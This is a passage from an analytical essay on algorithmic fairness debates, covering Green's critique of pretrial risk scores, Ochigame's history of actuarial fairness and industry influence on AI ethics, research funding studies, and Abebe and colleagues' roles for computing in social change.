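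Green isolates population inequity by imagining a score that is never wrong and is built on records free of human bias. Suppose again that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 500 people in A and 200 in B will reoffend. The score labels exactly those people "high". It is calibrated, because in both groups everyone labeled "high" reoffends and no one labeled "low" does. It also has error-rate balance, because it makes no errors in either group. The two metrics no longer conflict, but if a court jails everyone labeled "high", it jails 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Green objects that such a score "launders the products of historical discrimination" into neutral facts and then punishes people for the circumstances that discrimination put them in.

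The table compares the perfect score with two imperfect scores for the same groups. One is the calibrated score, and the other is the score with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30% in each group.

| | "High" in A | "High" in B | Gap | Non-reoffenders labelled "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score | 800 | 200 | 60 points | 320 in A, 80 in B |
| Equal error rates | 450 | 300 | 15 points | 100 in A, 160 in B |
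| Perfect score | 500 | 200 | 30 points | none |

Accuracy helps here. The perfect score keeps 300 more members of group A out of jail than the calibrated score does, and it halves the gap. But 30 points remain, and no further work on the algorithm can remove them.

A defender of the score would say that everyone jailed because of it was going to reoffend, and that many of the victims would also have come from group A. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy has argued that black Americans benefit from more law enforcement, a view that Butler disputes. The example is useful because even the perfect score can't settle that disagreement. Some researchers whom Green quotes say that the most promising way to make an algorithm fairer is to make it more accurate. They would have nothing left to improve in the perfect score, but the question of whether to jail people for their predicted crimes would remain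 unresolved. The narrowing claim is therefore right about anyone who considers only accuracy.

### Does the theorem prove what Green says it does?

Green reinterprets the conflict between fairness metrics as a conflict between two ideas of equality. Formal equality means treating similar people alike, whatever made them similar or different. Substantive equality means that groups have similar outcomes, even if that requires allowing for their different circumstances. Green assigns calibration to formal equality, because people with the same risk get the same score, and error-rate balance to substantive equality, because the groups suffer equally from false predictions. According to the theorem, the two metrics can't both hold in practice when base rates differ. Green regards this as a mathematical proof that formal equality, when a court applies it to groups that are already unequal, is "guaranteed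 to produce substantive inequality".

His own example undoes the proof. The perfect score has error-rate balance, as Green grants, and its outcomes are still as unequal as the base rates. Error-rate balance therefore can't stand for substantive equality. Some algebra shows how far apart they are. With p again standing for the base rate, and FPR and FNR for the two error rates, the share of a group with a "high" label is

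$$FPR + p\,(1 - FPR - FNR)$$

When two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their shares is

$$(p_A - p_B)(1 - FPR - FNR)$$

With error rates of 20% and 30%, the gap is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points. With no errors, it is 0.3 × 1, or 30 points. As long as the error rates stay equal across groups, making a score more accurate widens the gap in outcomes. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or the last bracket is zero, which happens when the score is no better than chance. Equal error rates are a reasonable goal, but they don't guarantee similar outcomes.

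Green's classification of the metrics was open to dispute. He notes that the legal scholar Sandra Mayson places calibration under disparate impact, the branch of American discrimination law that he associates with substantive equality.

A simpler argument survives, and it doesn't need the theorem. A calibrated score must, on average, equal a group's base rate, so group A's average score has to be higher. If a court jails people for high scores, group A will usually make up more of the jail population. "Guaranteed" is too strong, because the result also depends on what the court does with the scores. A court that jailed nobody could use a calibrated score and have equal outcomes. But Green is right that treating people alike according to their risk will tend to pass old inequalities on, and that Northpointe explained nothing by saying that the groups "happen to have different distributions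 of scores". Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, calls this habit of mind "naturalization", in which people ignore the history behind a racial inequality and so come to see it as natural.

### Epistemic reform

Since the trouble lies mostly outside the formula, Green proposes an "epistemic reform" rather than a better formula. By this he means a change in what people take risk scores to show. He wants the public to use the scores to judge the courts, which now use them to judge defendants. If using even a flawless score would put far more black people than white people in jail, he argues, the fault is in the practice of jailing people by risk.

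He compares this with *McCleskey v. Kemp*, another Supreme Court case from 1987. Warren McCleskey, a black man whom Georgia had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, presented statistics showing that the state used the death penalty disproportionately when the defendant was black and the victim white. The Court upheld the sentence. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with discriminatory purpose. The Court also attributed some of the variation between similar cases to discretion, which it considered essential to criminal justice. Green hopes that risk scores will weaken this excuse, because officials who sort defendants by formula can't so easily attribute a racial pattern to many people's separate judgements.

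This is hard to reconcile with the first half of his paper. If judges overrule scores as often as Green says, the state can still attribute a disparity to their discretion. It would also be hard to show a discriminatory purpose behind a formula that contains no question about race. Green doesn't expect data alone to persuade a court, and he cites the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS as an example. Epistemic reform looks more promising with legislators and voters, who can act on a disparity without proving anyone's intent. It also brings Green closer to the field he criticises, since he wants campaigners to use a theorem that fairness researchers proved. Abebe and colleagues draw a political lesson from the same theorem.

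### Green's work before and since

Green's opinion of pretrial scores has changed little since 2018, but his advice to data scientists has become much more constructive. He first made his argument in a workshop paper, *"Fair" Risk Assessments* (2018), which held that technical reforms "sanitize" the criminal justice system and should come only after systemic ones. He also conceded that scores could reduce incarceration and bias in the right circumstances. If courts were going to use them, he wanted judges to treat them as expert testimony for the state, so that the defence could cross-examine. He may have been blunter in person. The blogger behind Joho the Blog asked him at an early talk whether these tools drive out meaningful change and so should not be used, and recorded his answer as "Roughly, yes."

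*Data Science as Political Action*, which Green first posted later in 2018 and has since revised, places the argument within a general theory of reform. He borrows the social philosopher André Gorz's distinction between "reformist" reforms, which keep to what is practicable within the existing system, and "non-reformist" ones, which start from what people need and work back to a first step. Either kind can be small. Green classes pretrial risk scores as reformist and ending cash bail and pretrial detention as non-reformist. He compares data scientists who pursue only reformist reforms to a greedy algorithm, which always takes the next step that looks best and can get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but worse than others further away.

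The comparison suits his audience, but it assumes that someone knows where the higher hill is and that climbing the lower one makes the higher one harder to reach. The second assumption is the displacement claim, which an analogy can't establish. To show that the larger reform was within reach, Green cites a poll in which 71% of New York voters supported ending pretrial jail for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. That figure doesn't cover violent charges, where the case for preventive detention is easiest to make. Nationally, 46% of voters supported ending cash bail and 24% opposed it.

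Green also describes how data scientists might become more political. They would start with an interest in social problems, come to see those problems as political, use their existing methods for new purposes, and eventually build lasting ways of working with the communities concerned. He says he doesn't intend to stop data science "in its tracks", and he kept the phrase in the version in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022).

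*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) fixes the weak point in the 2020 argument. Green now writes that an algorithm can satisfy error-rate balance "while still reproducing racial hierarchy", and he treats the whole debate over metrics as a matter of formal fairness. Substantive equality is now the aim of ending social hierarchies rather than a metric, and reformers pursue it in two ways. One, which Green calls the relational response, is to reduce the difference between groups before anyone makes a decision, through policies such as schooling, welfare and affordable housing, which lower crime. If such policies cut the number of reoffenders in group A from 500 to 300, a court following a perfect risk score would jail 30% of that group instead of 50%.

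The other, structural response reduces the harm of getting a bad score. If a "high" label led to help with housing or treatment instead of jail, the perfect score would direct help to 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, and this inequality would benefit the group in greater need. Green considers algorithms only after choosing the reform, and only where they would assist it. He mentions states that use them to clear old criminal records, and statistical studies that supported campaigns against stop-and-frisk policing. He accepts the ordinary fairness metrics for decisions that neither reflect nor worsen a social hierarchy.

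The title is slightly overstated. The theorem applies to any imperfect score for groups with different base rates, including one used to allocate help. If a programme has too few places, calibration and equal error rates will conflict again over who misses out. Green is really claiming that the conflict matters much less when a wrong label no longer deprives people of their freedom, which seems right.

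Green's newest book is *Algorithmic Realism*, which MIT Press scheduled for October 2026 and says offers a "renewed, but realistic, optimism" about data science. In slides for a talk on the book, Green looks for a path between adding social concerns to the usual mathematical methods and merely taking those methods apart. He draws on the pragmatist philosophers William James and John Dewey for the view that an algorithm is only as good as its effects. He would ask whether an algorithm reduces social and material inequality instead of whether it is fair. This is a better question, but it makes his own case against risk scores harder to make, because only evidence from particular places can answer it. If a county used a score to halve its jail population, Green would have to count that in the score's favour, and then find out whether local support for ending detention had fallen.

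## Ochigame on fairness as a defence against regulation

Green examines how fair risk scores affect the reputation of prisons, while Rodrigo Ochigame asks who gains when fairness becomes a matter of calculation. Ochigame's answer is usually a company that would otherwise face a restrictive law. Ochigame makes this argument in two essays. The first, published in The Intercept in December 2019, accuses technology firms of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid binding limits. The second, *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, published in January 2020, gives historical precedents. In Ochigame's view, the idea that a calculation can be fair in itself keeps coming back when people object to being sorted by risk.

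### From church leases to Chappelle's bill

Ochigame's history starts well before anyone sorted people by risk, with English mathematicians of the 1620s who drew up tables for setting fair terms on church leases. In 1706 negotiators used compound interest to calculate what England should pay Scottish interests for accepting higher taxes in a union, and settled on £398,085 and 10 shillings. Leibniz hoped that philosophers would eventually settle their disputes by calculating on an abacus.

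These cases show only that people have long wanted to settle disputes by arithmetic. None of them was a defence against regulation. Two sides had to agree on the size of the Scottish payment, and compound interest was a reasonable way to calculate it. The cases that matter for Ochigame's argument are later ones, from American insurance.

In 1881 the life insurers Prudential and Metropolitan began giving black customers worse terms than white ones. Ochigame writes that they charged black customers more. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) describes equal premiums but smaller payouts for black customers, which also amounts to a higher price for the same cover. When civil rights activists objected, the companies pointed to average death rates.

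Julius Chappelle, a black state representative in Massachusetts who was born in South Carolina before the Civil War, proposed a bill against the practice in 1884. His opponents cited the death statistics. Chappelle and his allies talked instead about the future and stressed black Americans' potential to achieve equality. The bill passed, and Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and New Jersey passed similar ones.

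The Massachusetts law forbade "any distinction or discrimination" by race in premiums, but according to Barry and Charpentier, insurers found they could get round it by declining to sell. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, with Prudential's support, published a book on the higher death rate of black Americans. He argued that charging them the same rate as white people would be statistically unfair, and that the only way to obey the law was therefore not to insure them, and in practice black Americans became uninsurable.

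Ochigame leaves out this sequel, which both supports and weakens their argument. A company used statistics to get around a rule, as Ochigame would expect. But the rule was a binding law, which is what Ochigame wants for today's algorithms, and it fell short because it covered prices but not refusals.

### Actuarial fairness

By the 1970s the insurance industry called its position actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay according to their own predicted risk. Suppose an insurer covers 100 drivers and knows only that about 10 of them will each have a crash costing $10,000. It charges everyone $1,000. Then it learns that 20 of the drivers each have a 30% chance of a crash and the other 80 each have a 5% chance. Actuarial fairness now requires charging each of the 20 $3,000 and each of the 80 $500. The insurer still collects $100,000, but the riskier drivers pay six times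 as much as the others.

Barry and Charpentier express this division of risk with a standard formula. If Y is the cost of a person's claims and Θ is the information about risk that goes into the premium, then

$$\operatorname{Var}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \Theta)] + \operatorname{Var}[\mathbb{E}(Y \mid \Theta)]$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that the insurer carries. The second is the variation in premiums, which customers carry. With one price for everybody, the second term is zero. Splitting the drivers into two classes moves a ninth of the total to customers. If the insurer could predict every crash, customers would carry the whole total. Ten drivers would pay $10,000 each, 90 would pay nothing, and nobody would have any insurance. So fairness in insurance can't be only a matter of accuracy.

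The industry adopted the principle under pressure, as Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, recounts in *Supposedly 'fair' algorithms can perpetuate discrimination*, drawing on research by the historian Caley Horan. After the 1967 riots in poor black neighbourhoods, a panel appointed by President Johnson found that redlining had helped to keep such places poor. Insurers had drawn red lines on maps around districts they considered too risky, and without insurance people there couldn't get loans to buy or repair buildings. New laws banned redlining, but insurers continued it and defended themselves with statistics about the risks of particular neighbourhoods.

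In the late 1970s feminists joined the civil rights groups and attacked the use of sex in pricing. Insurers replied that sex predicted claims. They also ran advertisements to persuade Americans that pricing by risk was inherently fair, and presented the matter as too technical for activists to judge. According to Ochigame, this strategy had defeated the campaign for a federal unisex insurance law by the early 1980s.

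Horan's evidence casts doubt on the claim of objectivity. Training manuals for underwriters in the 1970s described women as unreliable, unstable in their work and incapable of making financial decisions. Barry and Charpentier also cite Horan's finding that insurers changed their categories over the century as politics and social values changed. However, Ochigame, Ito, and Barry and Charpentier all rely on Horan for this episode, so their agreement does not independently confirm it.

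Ito thinks the activists lost because they disputed the accuracy of particular statistics instead of asking whether insurance should work that way. In the lawsuits of the 1980s, for example, the plaintiffs argued that women cost car insurers less because they drove less, so it would be fair to price by mileage. They were asking for a better predictor, and so conceded that people should pay for their predicted risk. Chappelle, who won, had appealed to a future that the statistics could not describe.

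The contrast is suggestive, but it compares one state legislature in 1884 with Congress a century later. American states regulate most insurance, so Congress had a reason not to intervene, whatever the activists argued. Still, this is probably the best historical support for the narrowing claim, because the people who wanted change themselves accepted the narrower question.

### How far the comparison holds

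Actuarial fairness closely resembles calibration, one of today's fairness metrics, with predictions made in dollars. Each class of customer pays a premium equal to its expected claims. Northpointe used the insurers' argument when it defended COMPAS by showing that the tool's labels were about equally reliable for both races. Ito also makes this comparison.

Error-rate balance is different because it often requires a score that is less accurate or that means different things in different groups. An insurer in 1975 would probably have called that an unfair subsidy. Ochigame acknowledges that the insurers equated fairness with accurate prediction, whereas researchers now tend to treat fairness as competing with accuracy or profit. Insurers advertised actuarial fairness to protect their own prices, while ProPublica's reporters used error rates to attack a company's product.

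Ochigame answers that the definitions narrow the debate, as talk of inaccurate prediction did in the 1970s. That earlier talk left out whether private companies should price people by risk at all, and current talk of trade-offs leaves out the campaigns to restrict facial recognition and other systems by law. This claim is weaker than the essay's title suggests, and harder to test. Every definition leaves something out, and the omission matters only if people would otherwise have discussed what was omitted.

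Officials have sometimes discussed both, and in two insurance cases predictive accuracy didn't settle the argument. Barry and Charpentier describe American hearings on the use of credit scores to price insurance. The scores did predict losses, and insurers said this was because people with good credit were careful. Public representatives replied that the scores predicted whether people would file a claim after an accident, not whether they would have an accident, and that the underlying cause was money. Policymakers were then less willing to let insurers charge people more for being poor. In 2011, a European court prohibited the use of sex in insurance prices, on reasoning that compared sex with race as something a person can't influence.

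Ochigame spends one sentence on the precedent that best fits today's dispute. According to research by the social scientist Martha Poon, a proposed extension of anti-discrimination law in the 1970s would have banned the scorecards of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. The company appealed to statistical objectivity both to avoid the ban and to establish scoring as the proper way to comply with the law, and in this case a technical standard did replace a prohibition.

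### Three kinds of regulation

In their Intercept essay, Ochigame applies the same suspicion to the present. They distinguish three ways a government can treat a technology: leave it alone and rely on voluntary principles, pass moderate rules that encourage or require technical adjustments that don't seriously reduce profits, or pass restrictive rules that limit or ban it. On this account, industry favours the first two, and talk of bias and fairness suits that position. Large firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford compliance teams that smaller rivals can't.

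The essay's main example is facial recognition. In 2019 four cities banned their governments from using it, while Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law with tests for bias. Ochigame also lists what companies did as criticism of them grew. In January 2018 Microsoft published ethical principles that began with fairness. Facebook announced a tool called Fairness Flow that May, and IBM released AI Fairness 360 in September. In March 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on fairness in AI.

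The timing is consistent with a strategy, but it would look the same if companies were responding sincerely to criticism. Ochigame also defines moderate rules as those that don't conflict much with profits, so it isn't surprising that companies can tolerate them. Under this definition, a bias test strict enough to keep a product off the market would count as a restrictive rule. Whether fairness testing serves the industry therefore depends on how strict the test is and what happens to a product that fails it.

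They also trace the field's origins to a company. Microsoft researchers published an influential paper on algorithmic fairness in 2012. Its lead author, Cynthia Dwork, later told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that managers encouraged the research because Microsoft was building an advertising system that it wanted to be "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame accepts that Dwork's own intentions were honest. The remark is good evidence of a commercial motive, but a company that changes its product to avoid breaking discrimination law is doing roughly what the law is meant to make companies do.

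Others have made the same charge, but Ochigame had access to the emails, which most critics lacked. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of building an "industry" of "ethics washing", as reported in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). The legal scholar Elettra Bietti has since warned against dismissing ethical work wholesale on these grounds.

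### The quarrel at the Media Lab

Ito led the group Ochigame worked in. From 2017 he financed projects through the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which the Media Lab ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The fund's first director had led Google's global public policy work on AI. Most of the money came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who sat on Microsoft's board. The fund helped create the field's main conference, now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). The essay discloses that Omidyar also funds The Intercept, so his money supported both the fairness researchers and their critic.

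In 2018 Ochigame and colleagues at the lab wrote *Beyond Legitimation*, a paper on fairness, interpretability and accuracy in machine learning. Ochigame later said that this paper and related work led the group to oppose risk scores for pretrial detention altogether. They rejected adjustments meant to make the scores fair, because an adjusted score could help justify jailing people on a prediction. This is close to Green's position, and the group soon had a chance to apply it.

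The occasion was S.B. 10, a 2018 California law that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. Voters rejected it before it took effect. EFF, a digital rights group, explained that each county would have to sort everyone arrested into low, medium or high risk. The Judicial Council of California (2018) invited comments on its draft rules by 14 December. In November, staff at the Partnership on AI asked its academic members to help write a statement. Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had founded the Partnership in 2016, and the Media Lab was a member.

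Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. One wrote that it would "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting the problem as technical and therefore fixable with better data. Another warned of "legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". A third complained that no non-profit had any power in the Partnership. They urged Ito to leave the Partnership and make a public statement. Ito didn't, although he told the financier David Siegel in a message that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms such as pretrial risk scores. In another message he wrote that Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had helped set up the Partnership, had meant it to be more than "white washing". Neither man responded to requests for comment.

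These messages show that the Partnership's staff hoped to influence the law, since they told members "there is room to impact this legislation". They also show that several members thought the draft made risk scores more respectable, and that the head of the lab privately shared some of their concern but stayed. They don't show that any company told the staff what to write. Ochigame notes that none of the major firms in the Partnership sold pretrial risk scores, so they had no product to protect in this case. The firms might have wanted a precedent that would help them sell facial recognition, but the messages Ochigame quotes don't mention one.

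Ochigame's conclusion goes much further than the messages. They write that most well-funded work on ethical AI is aligned with the tech lobby's agenda, and that a corporate lobby had "conjured" the field. They give no count of that work, and they concede that some of it is "useful and nuanced". The claim about the field's origin is also hard to reconcile with their own history, in which people have repeatedly turned to fairness by calculation since the seventeenth century. On that account, five companies didn't need to create the interest in 2016. More plausibly, they found it already there and paid for the parts they liked.

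Other organisations with industry money responded differently to the same law. Ochigame lists the AI Now Institute among those that Microsoft and Google had partly funded, but it joined Upturn, Color Of Change and four other groups in submitting the comments titled *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018). They argued that a person's resemblance to a high-risk group can't show that only jail would secure the defendant's return to court. Human Rights Watch (2018) opposed both the risk tools and the unchecked discretion that the law gave judges. EFF urged "meaningful restrictions" on the tools, which is nearer to the Partnership's approach than to abolition, so companies were not alone in asking for safeguards.

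### What the Partnership published

The Partnership's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* appeared on 26 April 2019, with contributions from 30 to 40 member organisations. It criticised the tools more harshly than the quarrel over the draft would suggest. It sets out ten requirements for using such tools, and existing tools did not meet most of them. The first is that the data must measure what the tool is meant to predict. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, and the contributors knew of no tool whose developers had corrected for this with an independent source, such as surveys of victims. Other requirements cover bias, training for judges, openness to outside review and continued monitoring.

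The accompanying press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), recommends that policymakers either avoid using risk assessments in decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet the report's requirements. Logan Koepke of Upturn said in the release that, as far as the group knew, no American jurisdiction was close to meeting them. The report says that scores might reasonably help to release more people automatically, but should never be the sole basis for detaining anyone.

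It also takes up the critics' larger question. The contributors distinguish several standards for judging a risk score, such as whether it is as fair as the data allow and whether it improves on what judges already do. They prefer to ask whether it is better than other possible reforms, which might achieve the same goals more cheaply or with less risk to civil rights, and they write that legislatures should apply this test whenever they can. An organisation founded by technology companies was therefore telling legislators to compare fairer scores with other reforms, which counts against at least the strong form of the narrowing claim.

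In an essay published eight months later, Ochigame calls the report's language about individual hearings a "meek concession" but doesn't mention the advice to consider avoiding the tools. The objections from the Media Lab and others may have made the report tougher, in which case the non-profit members had more influence than they thought.

The ten requirements could still serve the purpose that Ochigame feared. Four days after the report was published, Arnold Ventures, which funded one of the most widely used pretrial scores, issued its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). It agreed with the report's "list of principles" and cited its own spending on research, its published formula and its support for training. It did not mention the option of not using risk scores. A list of conditions gives a product's backer something to agree with, even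 when the same report suggests not using the product.

Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, writes on his web page about the report that the participants could not agree on whether using such systems would ever be appropriate, but did agree on what a system would need in order to be appropriate, so they published that list of requirements. This looks like depoliticisation, and it did not require a corporate plot. A committee with members from technology companies and civil rights groups will tend to write down what its members agree on, and they are more likely to agree about data than about prisons.

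### Who pays for fairness research

A single dispute can't show how money affects a field. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) tried to measure how much of that money there is. They searched the personal websites and CVs of the computer science research faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. They counted faculty members as working on ethics if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

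| Faculty whose funding was known | Directly funded by a large technology company at some point |
|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) |
| Ethics of AI | 19 of 33 (58%) |

Under a broader definition that included graduate funding and past jobs, even internships, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers (97%) had some financial tie. But the table shows that ethics researchers were no more likely to have direct funding than AI researchers in general. If companies were buying off their critics in particular, one would expect a difference, though a modest one would be easy to miss with 33 people. The data are better evidence that large companies fund AI research of all kinds at elite universities.

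The study can't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the companies with the tobacco industry, which paid for research into other causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. The tobacco companies' intentions are known only because lawsuits exposed their documents, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that they can't prove a similar intention here. They think that funding warps research whatever the companies intend. The obvious check would be to compare the papers of funded and unfunded researchers, but on the broader definition only one person in this sample was unfunded.

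Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, come closer to the content of research, but through a single case. In 2021 FAccT published an audit of hiring software from a company called Pymetrics. The company had funded the academics and set the scope of the audit, and four of the eight authors worked for it, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed these arrangements. The audit found that the software met the company's chosen standard, and Pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubt that the paper would have appeared if the result had gone the other way. (They disclose a social tie of their own to the founder of a competing firm.)

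They contrast this with medicine, where reviewers have compared large numbers of studies and found that company-funded ones more often favour the company. No one seems to have done this for fairness research, where the existing evidence is testimony. Laufer and colleagues (2022) surveyed people involved in the FAccT conference for *Four Years of FAccT* and found that industry influence was one of their main worries. One respondent, whom Young and colleagues quote, said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

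The conference's accounts are at least public. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) report that the conference raised $365,000 from sponsors in 2022, which covered nearly half of its costs. Companies gave 71% of this money. A quarter of its 72-member steering committee had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences. Sponsors have no say over papers or speakers. In 2022 the committee voted to reject Google and Meta as sponsors, but it accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns.

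Corporate sponsorship is common across computer science. Wang (2026), in *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, recorded 19,124 corporate sponsorships at 168 of 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. The share of conferences with a corporate sponsor rose from under half to over 70% in the late 2000s, and machine learning and computer vision saw some of the largest later increases. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of language-processing research, found that 44 of 100 randomly chosen papers from a major 2022 conference had an author from industry. By comparison, fairness research looks fairly ordinary in its corporate ties. Barocas and Hildebrandt think FAccT draws more on non-corporate money than other computer science conferences do.

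Refusing corporate money would not make the field independent either. Barocas and Hildebrandt note that many foundations get their money from technology fortunes and invest their endowments in the same companies. An academic conference that sought foundation funding might also divert grants from the civil rights groups that fight these systems directly. Barocas and Hildebrandt would prefer governments to tax the companies and let independent public bodies distribute the money, but the conference had no government sponsors in 2022.

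## The case that technical work can serve reform movements

In January 2020, Abebe and five colleagues offered a partial defence of technical work at the field's main conference. They accept much of the criticism. They cite Green's work as close to their own, and they agree that computer scientists often take an unjust arrangement as given and optimise around it. But they think technical research can also help people who want to redesign an institution, provided it supports other kinds of political work and doesn't replace them. If they are right, the displacement claim is false of at least part of the field.

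"Roles for Computing in Social Change" describes four roles for computing. Computing can be a "diagnostic" that measures a social problem, a "formalizer" that makes officials state their goals exactly, a "rebuttal" that shows what software can't do, or a "synecdoche" that uses one algorithm to draw attention to an older and larger problem. Its authors were already part of the dispute. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had helped to prove the theorem about calibration and unequal errors, David Robinson had co-written the work on "zombie predictions" that Green uses, and Solon Barocas worked at Microsoft Research.

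### Measuring a problem

A diagnostic study treats an algorithm's output as evidence about the people and institutions behind it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. Abebe and colleagues think this was probably because people clicked on such advertisements more often when the name sounded black. If so, Sweeney measured a prejudice among internet users and showed how an advertising system passed it on. Such studies are especially useful when a company keeps its criteria secret.

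Abebe and colleagues argue that measuring a problem is less likely than trying to repair it to become a substitute for reform, because a measurement isn't offered as a solution. They would also treat the field's formal definitions of fairness as measuring tools, though researchers often present them as solutions. This would be a real concession to the critics, since much of the research they attack consists of making algorithms satisfy those definitions.

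They admit that an institution may start aiming at the measurement. American regulators treat it as a sign of possible discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of another. Suppose a company hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. It can adjust its screening until it hires 40% of the women and then stop, even if women keep leaving because of how their colleagues treat them. Companies can also keep outside testers away from their systems. And sometimes a measurement adds little because the problem is already well known and the will to address it is missing, as with the large numbers of prisoners and homeless people in the United States.

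### Stating a goal exactly

A programmer building a predictive model has to choose an outcome to predict, the data to predict it from and the score that counts as high, whereas a social worker can act in "the best interests of the child" without ever saying what those are. Green thinks officials hide their discretion in the programmer's choices. Abebe and colleagues think campaigners can challenge those choices, because a written definition is easier to argue with than a judge's hunch.

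Their example is pretrial risk. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether the defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many scores instead predict any missed court appointment, including those missed because the defendant had no transport or mixed up the date. Counting these with flight and violence makes defendants look more dangerous than they are. Once someone has written down what a score predicts, a defence lawyer can object to that definition.

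A goal can sound precise and still leave a choice open. Abebe, Kleinberg and Weinberg (2020), in *Subsidy Allocations in the Presence of Income Shocks*, studied how to divide a fixed budget among households at risk of financial ruin, using a model from insurance mathematics. Each household has a steady surplus of c dollars a month after its ordinary expenses. Shocks, such as a medical bill, arrive at random, β times a month on average, and cost an average of μ dollars each. The household is ruined if its savings ever fall below zero. If it starts with no savings, and its surplus exceeds the average monthly cost of shocks, then

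$$\text{chance of ruin} = \frac{\beta\mu}{c}$$

Suppose household A has a surplus of $100 a month and shocks that cost it $60 a month on average. Household B has a surplus of $400 and shocks averaging $320. A's chance of ruin is 60% and B's is 80%. The city has $50 a month to give away.

| | A's chance of ruin | B's chance of ruin | Expected number of ruined households |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 60% | 80% | 1.40 |
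| $50 to A | 40% | 80% | 1.20 |
| $50 to B | 60% | 71% | 1.31 |

The city should give the money to B if it wants to protect whichever household is worst off, but to A if it wants as few ruined households as possible, because $50 raises A's surplus by half and B's by only an eighth. In general, protecting the worst-off household means ranking households by βμ/c, while minimising the expected number of ruined households means ranking them by βμ/c² (if every household counts equally). The researchers prove that these two rankings can be exact opposites. Ranking by income, which many American assistance programmes use to decide eligibility, can be the reverse of either.

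A politician could describe both policies as helping the neediest families. The model is crude because it assumes a steady income and omits the ways families cut back, but it shows that that description leaves a political question unanswered.

Abebe and colleagues admit that officials may settle on a definition in private, without giving anyone outside the office a say. They also admit that officials tend to choose whatever data are cheapest, and that some values are hard to put into numbers. Formulas that score individuals also focus moral attention on individuals. Abebe and colleagues quote the psychologist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1979 that researchers should evaluate policies, not the students or welfare recipients the policies are for.

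The insurance case in Ochigame's history is a bad precedent for this role, since the insurers' exact definition of fairness helped them shut activists out of the debate. A written definition helps campaigners only if they can read it and whoever wrote it has some reason to listen to them.

### Showing what software can't do

In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was planning a programme called Extreme Vetting, which would use software to judge how likely visa applicants were to be "positively contributing" members of society. Computing experts wrote to the Department of Homeland Security that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of such traits. ICE later abandoned the plan. The letter may well have helped, though the order of events doesn't prove it. ICE could still have its staff vet the same people without the software.

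Abebe and colleagues also cite electronic voting and encryption. Over more than a decade, researchers persuaded many policymakers that a secure, anonymous and fully electronic voting system was infeasible. They also made officials less enthusiastic about "backdoors", which would let governments read encrypted messages. These are probably better evidence of influence than the letter, because the officials had been keen and changed their minds. But in all these cases the experts stopped a government from doing something new. That is worth doing, but structural reform would mean changing what the government already does.

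Opposing a technology on the grounds that it doesn't work can also backfire, as the criminologist Kevin Haggerty argued in 2009 about campaigns against surveillance cameras. He pointed out that this argument makes "functioning" the only standard, when the real nightmare might be a system that functions perfectly. When critics complain that a surveillance technology doesn't work, he wrote, "one wonders if they would be thrilled if it did." Manufacturers may even use the complaints as a list of improvements to make. Abebe and colleagues, who quote Haggerty at length, think researchers on facial recognition have mostly avoided this problem by warning about accurate systems as well as inaccurate ones, and credit Hassein with being the first to distinguish the two concerns.

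Objections based on error rates are the most vulnerable to Haggerty's trap, because errors can fall. In 2018, advocates told policymakers that automated tools were "technically infeasible" for jobs such as removing extremist content from social media. Language software has improved so much since then that anyone who relied on that claim now needs a different argument. The theorem about risk scores should last longer, because better predictions don't escape it unless they are perfect. Perfect prediction, however, is the case in which Green most wants to go on objecting. The experts' letter on visas was harder to answer, since nobody can make a prediction more accurate when there is no agreed fact to check it against. The agency's way around that would have been to predict something countable instead, such as whether a person had a job.

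Abebe and colleagues also worry about the opposite mistake of rejecting software because it is imperfect. No software can find all the hate speech on a platform, but that doesn't excuse the platform from using software that finds some of it.

### An algorithm as a way into a larger problem

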